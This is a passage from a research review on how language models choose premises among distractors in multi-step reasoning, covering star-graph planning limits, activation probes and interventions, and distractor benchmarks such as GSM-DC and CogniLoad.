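The model sees the graph, the start and the goal, and must give the first node on the correct branch. The depth m, which the researchers call the number of planning steps, is the number of nodes on each branch, not counting the centre. The example with Peggy and Judy has depth 3. The researchers left out depth 2 because the correct node would be directly connected to the goal. A model that works backward needs only m − 1 lookups to reach the first node, so limits of three, five and seven steps correspond to two,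 four and six lookups.

Because guessing is easier with fewer branches, they convert accuracy into a skill score for k branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill score of 0 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill score of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passes a depth if it does better than chance for at least one of five values of k (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), at a significance level of 0.00001. A model that passes may therefore still be far from reliable at that depth.

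The researchers trained each model on graphs of only one depth, so it couldn't learn from shorter branches first. If it passed, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the next depth.

| Model | Method | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
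| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning turned off | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the task. OpenAI doesn't offer it for GPT-5.4, so that result is a lower bound on what the model could learn. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so seven is probably no longer the limit.

The smallest model, with eight layers, learned to check only three steps, although Ma and Sojoudi's formula puts the capacity of eight layers at 33 steps under more generous assumptions. Versions with 16 and 32 layers did no better.

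Xu and colleagues' training data contained only the first node, so models couldn't use the Clever Hans cheat. Because training still failed at greater depths, the cheat can't be the whole problem. The other half of Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation fits better, namely that one all-or-nothing token is too little to learn a long sequence of lookups from.

### Any neighbour first, the right branch later

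Training typically had two stages. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which raised its accuracy to chance. Then it either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. The smallest model didn't complete even the first stage with ten branches, while the large models failed only in the second.

The first stage produces a kind of heuristic, in which the model takes a step that is possible from its current position without checking where the step leads. In a distractor problem with one correct premise and one distractor at each fork, such a model would choose between them at random and have a distractor ratio r of 0.5.

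Success also varied erratically with the number of branches. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four and five branches but at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed with four branches but had a skill of 0.98 with ten, which should be harder. A fixed limit on what the models can compute is unlikely to produce this pattern. It seems more likely that in each training run the model either learned the strategy or didn't, so more runs might have raised some of the limits.

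Models that had found the strategy could use it on deeper problems than they could learn it from. Large models trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never rose above chance, but models trained on depth 5 could solve some problems at those depths. Many of their wrong answers were nodes on the right branch, as though the models had traced the path back from the goal and stopped too early. For Qwen2.5-7B, which learned only depth 3, such answers made up 95% of errors.

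GPT-5.4, which had no training on the task, declined more gradually than the fine-tuned models, so the word "ceiling" suits it less well. With solved examples in the prompt, its skill was 0.98 or higher at depth 4, between 0.70 and 0.92 at depth 5, and between 0.36 and 0.76 at depth 6. Without examples, its official limit is depth 5, but it still scored above chance at depth 6 for all five numbers of branches. Together, those five results are far too good to be luck. None passed the threshold alone, because the threshold is strict and each score is based on only 100 graphs.

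In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write out the path backward from the goal before answering. These models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested, after 20 training updates. Writing the steps turns one long search into a series of single lookups, much like the reversed answers of Bachmann and Nagarajan. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast for shortest paths. After training on about 340,000 graphs, a small transformer could solve large new graphs only if it wrote intermediate steps.

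Results on other tasks also suggest that models can do only short chains of reasoning without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could give a person's birth year when they could find it only through a second person. Most models trained on general text stayed near chance, and only those with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the improvement since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in each forward pass.

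### What limited foresight can explain about distractors

These limits matter for the stepwise distractor experiment. Aoki and colleagues used teacher forcing and recorded only the next step, and their worked examples went straight from premise to premise. The model had no room to trace the path in writing first, as reasoning models can, so it had to do any checking before it named the next person.

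Star graphs with two branches give a rough idea of what r would be without any cue. The table converts Xu and colleagues' skill scores for models given neither training nor solved examples. The conversion assumes that every wrong answer was a choice of the other branch.

| Distance to the goal | GPT-4o, implied r | GPT-5.4, implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
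| 6 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

For GPT-4o, r falls steeply between distances 5 and 3, although a star graph contains no names to match. Limited foresight alone can therefore produce a falling curve like the one Aoki and colleagues found. In the fixed-pull model, limited foresight would be the part that depends on distance. The comparison is loose, because each figure comes from only 100 graphs, with a margin of error of up to about 0.10, and Aoki and colleagues tested GPT-4 on sentences with many more distractors.

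Judging by the table, GPT-5.4 would make few mistakes without a cue at the distances that Aoki and colleagues analysed (4, 3 and 2). Anyone repeating the experiment with this model would need to include forks five or more steps from the answer to find where it can no longer look far enough ahead.

Limited foresight doesn't as easily explain an r above 0.5, which Aoki and colleagues found in many cases, because a lack of information only brings r to the chance level. Something else must draw the model to the distractor. It could be the cue or some other difference between the two sentences. Experiments on star graphs can't show which, because the graphs are built without such differences.

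The nearest evidence that a model falls back on a surface feature when it can't search far enough comes from a related task, deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained transformers on this task. According to its analysis, a transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, or nine steps for two layers. When many connected training graphs exceeded this limit, search couldn't give the right answer, and training favoured a shortcut based on how many connections each node has. Giving more weight to graphs within the limit suppressed the shortcut.

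This shows how a limit on search can lead a model to use a heuristic if the heuristic's cue predicts the answer in training. Shared names may be such a cue, since a sentence about the person in the question is usually relevant. But the shortcut in this study comes from the structure of the graph, and nobody seems to have shown the same process for name overlap or early position.

Small changes to star graphs could test both cues. The existing answers might be enough to test position. The connections appear in random order, so researchers could check whether models tend to pick the neighbour listed first at depths they can't handle.

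To test the effect of names, the graph could be rewritten as an apple problem with five branches, where one of the four wrong branches starts with Judy's mother. If the name had no effect, about a quarter of the model's wrong choices would be her branch. A larger share at depth 8 would show that the name makes the model more likely to choose a branch when it can't check the path.

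## Evidence from models' internal states

The experiments so far infer how a model chooses from what it writes. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network, called activations, while the model chooses a premise. They have three main tools:

- A probe is a small model that researchers train to read something from the activations, such as whether the answer depends on Walter's number.
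- An attention map shows how much weight a token gives to each earlier token when the network gathers information from them. The components that do this gathering are called attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them.
- An intervention changes the activations while the model runs. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, which they call ablation, or replace it with the output from a different problem, which they call patching.

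If a probe can read "Judy" from the activations, the information is there, but only an intervention, such as changing the activations, can test whether the model uses it. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that many attention heads carry information about whether an answer is correct, but that changing a head's activations alters the answer for only a few of these heads. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in a form that a simple probe can't read.

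Attention maps have a similar weakness. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models attended more to distractors when they answered incorrectly, but a model may also attend to a distractor in order to rule it out.

### When the final answer becomes readable

A model that had solved the Peggy problem in advance would have the answer, 9, in its activations before it wrote the first step. Xu, Yu and colleagues (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, 2026) looked for such early answers in 12 tasks, ranging from counting to general knowledge. They tested the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. They used probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the chain of thought.

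In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. When a model had counted all but the last digit, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97 for the 7B model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In Cycle, the model must determine whether two points in a graph lie on the same loop, and the probes could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

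On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes beat chance within the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks this early signal was less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues therefore describe it as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan.

They also tried to predict how long the reasoning would be. This worked well for Parity, but reasoning length there depends mostly on input length, which the model has just read. It worked poorly for Cycle, where reasoning length depends on the path between the two points.

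These results are good evidence that the models don't calculate the answer far in advance, but they provide little evidence about how models choose premises. The model has to count every digit in Parity, and only one arrow leaves each point in Cycle, so neither task involves choosing between a correct premise and a distractor. A model could also have planned every step of Parity without having calculated the answer, because one uncounted digit can reverse the answer.

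### Whether the model can tell which quantities it needs

Part 2.1 of the series *Physics of Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the distractor experiments. Ye, Xu and colleagues trained a 12-layer model from scratch on synthetic word problems with up to 20 stated quantities in random order. The training solutions included only the quantities needed for the answer. On new problems of the same kind, the model was right 99% of the time and took almost no unnecessary steps.

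The researchers then tested whether the model could identify the necessary quantities before it wrote anything. They cut off the text after the question, added the description of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer depended on that quantity. The same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained network.

They also replaced the question with one about another quantity in the same problem, which made the model take more unnecessary steps. The table gives the percentage of quantities that the probe classified correctly. Training problems had at most 15 operations.

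| Operations in the original problem | Original question, all quantities | New question, all quantities | New question, only unneeded quantities that the model calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.8 | 93.4 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 98.7 | 94.9 | 38.6 |
| 23 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 35.9 |

The last column compares the probe's errors with the model's behaviour. When the model calculated a quantity it didn't need, the probe, applied before the solution began, had usually misclassified that quantity as necessary. This is stronger evidence than high probe accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation, since a confusing problem could cause the two errors independently.

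Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has already identified all the necessary quantities when it finishes reading the question. Their method can't quite show this, because the network processes the added description with all its layers before the probe reads the result, and it may determine only then whether the quantity is necessary. The comparison with an untrained network rules out the possibility that the probe alone determines this, but it doesn't show when the trained network does.

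### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference is that Xu and colleagues probed for the answer itself, while Ye and colleagues probed for which quantities the answer depends on. A model can represent that Judy's number of apples depends on Walter's without representing that Judy has 9.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) probed for values needed to reach the answer and for values that weren't. One of their problems has the form A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5, and asks for A, so C is a distractor. The table shows how often probes could read each value in Qwen2.5-7B at the best position and layer.

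| Variable | Before the chain of thought | During the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| A, the answer | 17.2% | 100% |
| B, needed for A | 47.7% | 100% |
| C, the distractor | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The low figure for A before the chain of thought agrees with Xu and colleagues' findings. Kudo and colleagues suggest, based on the figures for C, that the model may avoid calculating values it doesn't need. But B was barely more readable than C before the chain of thought. The gap grew only once the model was writing a solution that gives B's value and leaves out C. The distractor was also always the third equation in both the test problems and the worked examples, so the model could have learned to skip it by position.

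Their interventions are more informative. Changing activations in the chain of thought could change the final answer, but changing activations in the problem text after the model had written its reasoning did not. So the model used the steps it had written, at least in these short arithmetic problems.

Training probably explains part of the disagreement too. Ye and colleagues' model was trained only on minimal solutions, so it had to learn which quantities to leave out. Its training data also contained many short problems, and Frydenlund found that easier cases can help a model learn a search. General-purpose models learn from text that may have neither feature. But training can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' 7B model was also trained on its tasks.

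One could make a direct comparison by applying the necessity probe to a general-purpose model on the five-step apple problems. If the probe were less accurate farther from the answer, that would support the idea that the model has less information about the path at those points, but it wouldn't show that the model uses this information.

### Circuits that select a premise

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing a premise. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied problems of the form "A is the father of B, B is the father of C". The model has to name A's grandchild, with other families included as distractors.

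During about the first 400 training steps, a three-layer network trained on abstract versions of the problem with five families learned to guess among the five grandchildren. Attention maps suggest that it told a grandchild (C) from a father (B) because B appears once as a child and once as a parent, and these two contributions cancel out, while C appears only as a child. Around step 800, the network abruptly began to follow the right family, finding B in the second layer and C in the third.

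Llama2-7B behaved like the network in its early stage. Adding one distracting family halved the probability it gave to the correct answer. After training on 1,000 problems with one distracting family, the model also did well on problems with four. Guo and colleagues had predicted this from the small network, which supports their account well. But similar behaviour doesn't prove that both models use the same circuit.

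In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) intervened on larger models. One problem contains the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states which of A, B and D are true, and asks about C. The second rule is a distractor. In Gemma-2-9B, one attention head placed over 85% of its attention, on average, on the conclusion of the relevant rule, which is C in this example. Other heads then moved this information, found the relevant fact and selected the first word of the solution.

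To check these roles, the researchers patched in activations from a problem with a different question, which shifted the model towards the other answer. But the first stage could be name matching rather than a goal-directed choice, because only one rule contains C, so matching the question's name always finds the right rule. The next stage is better evidence of a goal-directed choice, because the model has to pick the fact about A, which the question doesn't mention.

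Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, looked at premise selection at steps inside a written solution. They made pairs of problems that differed in one fact, so that the correct next premise also differed. They then patched activations from one problem into the other and measured how much of the original preference returned:

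recovery = (preference after patching − preference in the altered problem) / (preference in the original problem − preference in the altered problem)

Here, preference means the model's score for the original premise minus its score for the replacement. If it is 4 in the original problem, −2 in the altered one and 3.7 after patching, then patching recovers 5.7 of the 6 points lost, or 95%. In the five models tested, patching about 3% of the heads restored nearly all of the preference. Zeroing a similar share of heads chosen for their part in selecting premises and rules reduced the accuracy of individual steps almost to zero. Zeroing random heads reduced accuracy much less.

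These heads matter for selecting a premise, but the experiment doesn't show that they select it because it leads to the answer. The worked examples followed a fixed search order, and the model had to choose an available fact that came next in that order. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that setting heads to zero can put the network in an unnatural state, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the heads' normal function.

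### Heuristics inside arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) shows how researchers can identify a heuristic inside a model and remove it. The heuristics in this paper are patterns in numbers, not cues for choosing premises. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many such weak rules together produce the answer, 158.

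About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic. Removing the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The same comparison would be useful in distractor research, because removing a name cue should also matter mainly in problems that contain the cue.

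The arithmetic results also show that many heuristics acting together can produce the correct answer, so a heuristic doesn't have to compete with a separate, careful method. In the apple problems, a correct choice near the answer could also come from several weak cues that happen to agree.

### Interventions on distractors

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant text lowers a model's score for the right answer. For example, writing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score for "Berlin". They found about ten attention heads per model, or 1% of the total, that attended to irrelevant text and supported the right answer less when that text was present.

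Blocking these heads from attending to the context recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks. On GSM-IC it recovered 58.5%, which would bring accuracy that had fallen from 80% to 60% back to about 72%. The researchers had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, so the result suggests a general form of interference rather than a special mechanism for choosing premises.

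The study also shows that attention maps can be misleading. Some middle-layer heads that identify relevant information attended little to the irrelevant text. Blocking the middle-layer heads from attending to that text barely helped, but replacing their outputs with those from a run without the text restored 41–90% of the lost score, so the text had affected these heads indirectly.

Even the blocking experiment doesn't isolate the distractor's effect. When a head can't attend to one part of the text, it gives more weight to the rest, including the question. Kukreja and colleagues found that this extra weight contributed to the improvement. They also measured only final accuracy on the word problems, not which premise the models chose.

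Qu and Gomes come closer to testing premise choice. They used NoOp problems, which include an extra clause that suggests a needless calculation. In Llama-3.3-70B, they replaced the activations for these problems with those for the neutral versions. This fully restored the probability of the correct answer when done at layers up to 22 of 80, but hardly helped by layer 36. The wrong operations therefore seem to become fixed between these layers.

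The researchers then found 134 heads in these layers that made the model less likely to start a sentence about the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for random heads. The comparison with random heads matters because every answer in this test was wrong to begin with, so any disturbance could only raise the score. Removing the 134 heads more than halved accuracy on problems that the model normally solved, so they do more than resist distractors.

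Their probe results are also relevant to the name cue. At the position where the model is about to answer, the probes could read names from the story in early layers but not after layer 22. If the same is true when a model chooses a premise, a shared name would have to influence the choice early in the network or through activations at other tokens. This is only a hint, because the probes could have missed information in another form.

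A simpler mechanism might also contribute to the name effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* found that models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. A sentence about "Judy's mother" begins with "Judy", so the name in the question could make the model more likely to start that sentence, regardless of how the sentence continues.

Two studies extended this work. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads that could be blocked to remove the effect for whole sentences. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found interventions that reduced the influence of factual distractors while better preserving normal completions. Neither appears to have tested how models choose premises in a multi-step problem.

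### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have removed a surface cue from a model's activations and then measured which premise the model chooses at each distance from the answer. Researchers could do this with the five-step apple problems. Using teacher forcing, they would remove the internal signal that a premise shares a name with the question, then record how strongly the model prefers the distractor to the correct premise at each step.

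Researchers would have to intervene after the question, for instance at the last token before the model names the next person. The question comes after the premises, and these models can only use earlier text, so the activations for "Judy's mother" can't reflect that the question is about Judy.

Researchers could find the signal by comparing activations for a distractor about "Judy's mother" with those for one about "Zoe's mother", averaged over many problems with different names. Both versions mention a mother, but only one name matches the question. As controls, they could remove a random signal of the same size, and remove the name signal from problems without the cue. Both should have little effect.

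The possible results would mean different things:

- The preference for the distractor falls by the same amount in log-odds at every distance. This would support a fixed pull.
- The preference falls a lot far from the answer and hardly at all near it. This would support switching, especially if the same pattern appeared within individual problems.
- Nothing changes, although replacing Judy's name in the text does reduce distractor choices. The name would then be acting through a signal that the researchers missed, or other heads would be compensating for the removal.
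- The model takes the distractor less often but chooses another wrong premise instead. The cue would then have affected which mistake the model made, while the model still lacked information about the correct path.

If changing the name in the text has no effect near the answer, the model's internal signal for the name may have disappeared, or it may still be present without influencing the choice. Researchers could test this by copying the signal from a step far from the answer into a step near it. If the model then took the distractor more often, the signal had been missing or weaker near the answer, and if nothing changed, the model had stopped responding to it.

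For reasoning models, the experiment should also let the model write freely before it answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, set three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero. The model's direct answers fell to chance, but it again got every answer right when it used a chain of thought. An intervention that changes a model's immediate choice may therefore have little effect once the model can write out its reasoning.

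To find out whether the model also checks the path, researchers would have to remove the information about which premises the answer needs, such as the signal that Ye and colleagues probed for. If the model uses this information, removing it in the earlier fixed-pull example would raise the distractor ratio r from 0.20 to 0.65 two steps from the answer. Four steps away, where the model had no such information, r would stay at 0.65. If r didn't rise near the answer, the model's correct choices there would need another explanation, such as a preference for names that appear more often.

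## Benchmarks that vary the number and kind of distractors

Most of the experiments so far put one distractor in a problem, or one at each step. Newer benchmarks add many more, and their results seem to conflict. In 2025, Yang and colleagues added up to 15 distractors to arithmetic problems, and the share of five-step problems that GPT-4.1 solved without a mistake fell from 26% to 2%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to short logic problems. Nine of its 16 models, all small enough to run on one graphics card, never fell below 95%.

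The number of distractors clearly isn't what decides the result. What seems to matter more is how a distractor relates to the solution. In the problem about Peggy, Walter and Judy, a distractor could take three forms:

- Disconnected: "Frank has 1 more apple than Heidi." Neither person has anything to do with Peggy, Walter or Judy, so the sentence never offers a next step.
- Attached: "Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy." Once the model has Peggy's number it can calculate this one too, so the sentence offers a false path.
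- Look-alike: "Judy Wilson has 12 apples." This resembles an answer to the question, so it competes with the answer itself.

### Distractors attached to the solution graph

Yang and colleagues built each problem in their benchmark, GSM-DC, from a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program first sets the path to the answer. It then turns unused quantities into distractors, either by giving them a number or by making them depend on quantities already in the graph. Nothing on the path depends on a distractor, so the distractors don't change the answer.

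In one example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than that, and Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. One distractor is that Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets, a disconnected fact. Another is attached to the path, because it defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of all three quantities on it.

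GSM-DC mixes attached and disconnected distractors. Its distractors reuse a few places and shops, so many of them contain a name that also appears in the question.

A program reads the model's written solution and gives it three scores, each either 0 or 1:

- Step accuracy is 1 if every equation is correct and uses only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- Path accuracy is 1 if the solution includes every dependency it needs and no extraneous quantity. Wrong arithmetic doesn't count against it.
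- Answer accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct.

Path accuracy comes closest to measuring which premises a model selects, but its definition is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues say it checks whether the reasoning stays within the graph after distractors are added. If "extraneous" in their definition means outside that graph, a model could calculate a distractor and still pass. The scores also cover whole solutions, so they can't give the distractor ratio r at each step.

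Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of five-step problems with one distractor and in 19% of those with 15. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so 2% means two fully correct solutions.

GPT-4.1 failed 74% of these problems with only one distractor, which suggests that something else about them was hard. The models had five worked examples and a background section that stated the relevant dependencies, but they also had to follow a strict format and do arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 5 counts (so the answer to the Meat Market problem is 1, not 16). The experiment didn't test problems without distractors, so there is no baseline score for comparison.

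Answer accuracy stayed higher than the other two scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned the answer format from the examples. Another reason could be that only five answers are possible, so a model that doesn't follow the correct path still has about a one in five chance of guessing right.

### The claimed power law

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate E grows with the number of distractors m roughly as a power law, E ∝ m^δ. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a δ of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, and they conclude that distractors do more harm when the solution is longer.

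The exponent for five steps doesn't match their own scores. Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81% as m went from 1 to 15, so

δ = ln(81 / 57) / ln(15) ≈ 0.13

An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8, raising it from 57% to more than 200%, which is impossible. For GPT-4.1, the rise from 74% to 98% gives an exponent of 0.10. If 0.49 is replaced with 0.13, the exponent is barely higher than the one for two-step problems. Distractors may still do more harm in longer problems, but these exponents aren't evidence that they do.

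The published figure might come from another measure of error. Grok-3-Beta's odds of an error rose from 57/43 to 81/19, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.43. A power law for the error rate can't hold for long anyway, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

The choice of scale also affects the comparison between models. Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1 both lost exactly 24 percentage points, but the odds of a fully correct solution fell by a factor of about 3 for Grok-3-Beta and about 17 for GPT-4.1. The factor for GPT-4.1 is very rough, since one more correct solution would lower it to about 11.

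### Rules that lead nowhere

In the distractor test of Islam and colleagues, four rules form a chain: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on to X4. Given that X0 is true, the model must decide whether X4 is true. The distractors are extra rules that use other symbols, such as "if Y0 then Y1". All the symbols are random strings, so the wording contains no clues to the answer.

Only one rule ever continues from the fact that the model has just derived, however many rules the researchers add. The lookahead L is therefore 1 with 128 distractors, as it is with none, and the Clever Hans cheat is enough to solve the problem. The extra rules only make the right one harder to find in the text.

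Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 95% with up to 32 distractors, and the other, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 90%. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% with 64 distractors, and five other models fell below 95% with 128.

Each of these scores comes from only 20 trials, so a model that scored 90% made two mistakes. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 19 out of 20 right about 39% of the time. A perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. Several perfect scores in a row are better evidence, but the test can't show small effects.

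A bigger problem is that the correct answer is always "True". A model that always wrote "True" would score 100%, and some of the models may have come close to doing that. In a separate test without distractors, all seven ordinary chat models scored 100% on chains of 128 rules. They could write at most 128 tokens, which isn't enough to go through 128 rules, and much larger models have trouble checking more than a few steps of a branching graph without writing them out. The chat models scored close to zero when a contradiction in the rules made "Indeterminate" the correct answer, usually because they still answered "True".

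Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark needs balanced answers. The results for reasoning models are more informative. For example, gpt-oss-20b made no mistakes with 128 distractors and recognised 72.5% of the contradictions, so it can't have been answering "True" every time. Qwen3.5-9B also made no mistakes with 128 distractors, and it recognised 42.5% of the contradictions.

### Testing the explanation

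False paths would explain why 15 distractors can hurt performance more than 128, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. GSM-DC's distractors share names with the question, while the logic test's distractor rules share nothing with it. GSM-DC also requires every equation to be correct, while the logic test requires only one correct word, and the models tested were different. A proper comparison would add attached and disconnected distractors to the same problems, with and without a shared name, and score all the answers the same way.

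*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, October 2026) came close to this. It gave models descriptions of recent scientific papers and their references, and asked whether one paper could be reached from another by following citations in either direction. In every question, at least one false path as long as the true one leads away from each of the two papers. A model therefore can't avoid the forks by working backwards from the second paper, though it could in a star graph.

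The researchers also padded the text with computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia articles, or papers with no citation link to the ones in question. The kind of padding made no reliable difference to accuracy. This is good evidence that text isn't especially harmful just because it resembles the relevant facts, since unlinked papers look just like linked ones.

Longer paths did lower accuracy. When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the five GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes/no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Asking for more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. The other three models in the test belong to Google's Gemini 3 family.

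The result fits the idea that long searches are hard because of false paths. But the false paths get longer along with the true one, so part of the decline could come from length alone. Repeating the test with the same true paths and no false ones would show whether it does.

Strong models can cope with many attached distractors if the false paths are short. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) presents logic problems with up to 20 distractor rules that share terms with the real ones. One of its methods copies a real rule and replaces one term with a new one, so "if A then B" could yield "if A then X", where X is a dead end.

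| Model | No distractors, % correct | 20 distractors, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |

With 576 problems at each level, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from two mistakes to seven, which could be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 54 more mistakes, too many for chance to explain. Zheng and colleagues also concluded from a check on Qwen3-32B that the distractors themselves lowered its accuracy, not the added length.

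OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests, and there seem to be no results for them on benchmarks that vary distractors in this way.

### False chains that branch at each step

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) built false paths into questions about documents. They started from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, such as "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" To keep models from answering from memory, they replaced the real names along the reasoning path with invented ones.

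They then added false chains, one branching off at each step, so a question with four steps gets four false chains. In the *UHF* example, a chain that branches at the first step could lead to a company connected to the film in some other way, and then to a person connected with that company. The false names are of the same type as the true ones, so a model can't find the founder by looking for the only person in the text.

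If any false path were enough to make accuracy collapse, these distractors should have lowered it sharply. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, as of the paper's publication in July 2026.

| Documents | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Invented names | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Invented names and false chains | 19.3 | 47.7 or 44.3 |

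Yun and colleagues give two different scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with false chains, and the lower one is probably correct. The overall score can't be 47.7%, because Gemini scored at most 45.1% on questions with two, three or four steps. If so, the false chains lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points, rather than the 3.1 in their analysis. Changing the names still lowered accuracy more for both models.

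This is probably because the question states which connection to follow at each step. A model looking for the distributor of *UHF* can reject a company that only advertised the film without following that path further. The apple problems don't specify which step to take, so the model has to look further ahead. A false path should therefore mislead a model most when its first step looks as good as the correct one.

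CRiT-QA does not show whether models are more easily misled at an early step or a late one, which is close to what Aoki and colleagues asked about distance. Every question contains all of its false chains at once, and there are no separate scores for each branching point. Accuracy falls with the number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 43.5% of two-step questions and 31.1% of four-step questions. But the longer questions also contain more false chains, so the drop could come from the extra steps or the extra false chains.

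### More distractors, fewer necessary steps

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles about people whose clothes, hair colour or location keep changing. A typical statement is "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music", and the final question asks for a fact about one person, such as the colour of Brent's socks. Only statements that change something about that person are relevant, and the rest are distractors.

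These distractors don't contain a name that would show that they are irrelevant. To ignore the statement about green socks because it doesn't apply to Brent, a model has to work out what colour his socks are at that point. If it gets the colour wrong, it may apply a distractor to him and carry that error into later steps.

The researchers varied the share of relevant statements from 5% to 95%. Many of the 22 models did worst when the share was between 25% and 50%. GPT-5 scored 97% with the fewest relevant statements, 89% in the middle of the range and 91% with the most. Each score is based on about 200 puzzles, so the drop from 97% to 89% is unlikely to be chance, but the rise to 91% could be.

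GPT-5 therefore did best when almost every statement was a distractor. But the total number of statements was fixed, so adding distractors also removed relevant statements. In a puzzle of 100 statements, going from 5 distractors to 95 cuts the number of times the model has to update Brent from 95 to 5. The curve combines the effects of more distractors and fewer updates, so it isn't evidence that distractors help.

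Still, the result is evidence that a large number of distractors needn't cause many errors, even when they have the same form as the relevant statements and the model has to check each one. The existing puzzles could provide a cleaner test, because some settings have the same number of relevant statements:

| Total statements | Share relevant | Relevant statements | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
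| 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |

Any difference in accuracy between these rows would come from the added distractors and the length they add to the puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues released their puzzles, so anyone could make this comparison on newer models too.

### Documents that resemble the question

*Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench in January 2026, which adds a random document, a random chat history, or material that resembles the question to 11 existing tests. The table compares random documents with question-like material on two of the tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

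| Model | MuSiQue: none / random / look-alike | AIME 2025: none / random / look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 | 87.7 / 81.3 / 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 | 93.0 / 86.7 / 90.0 |
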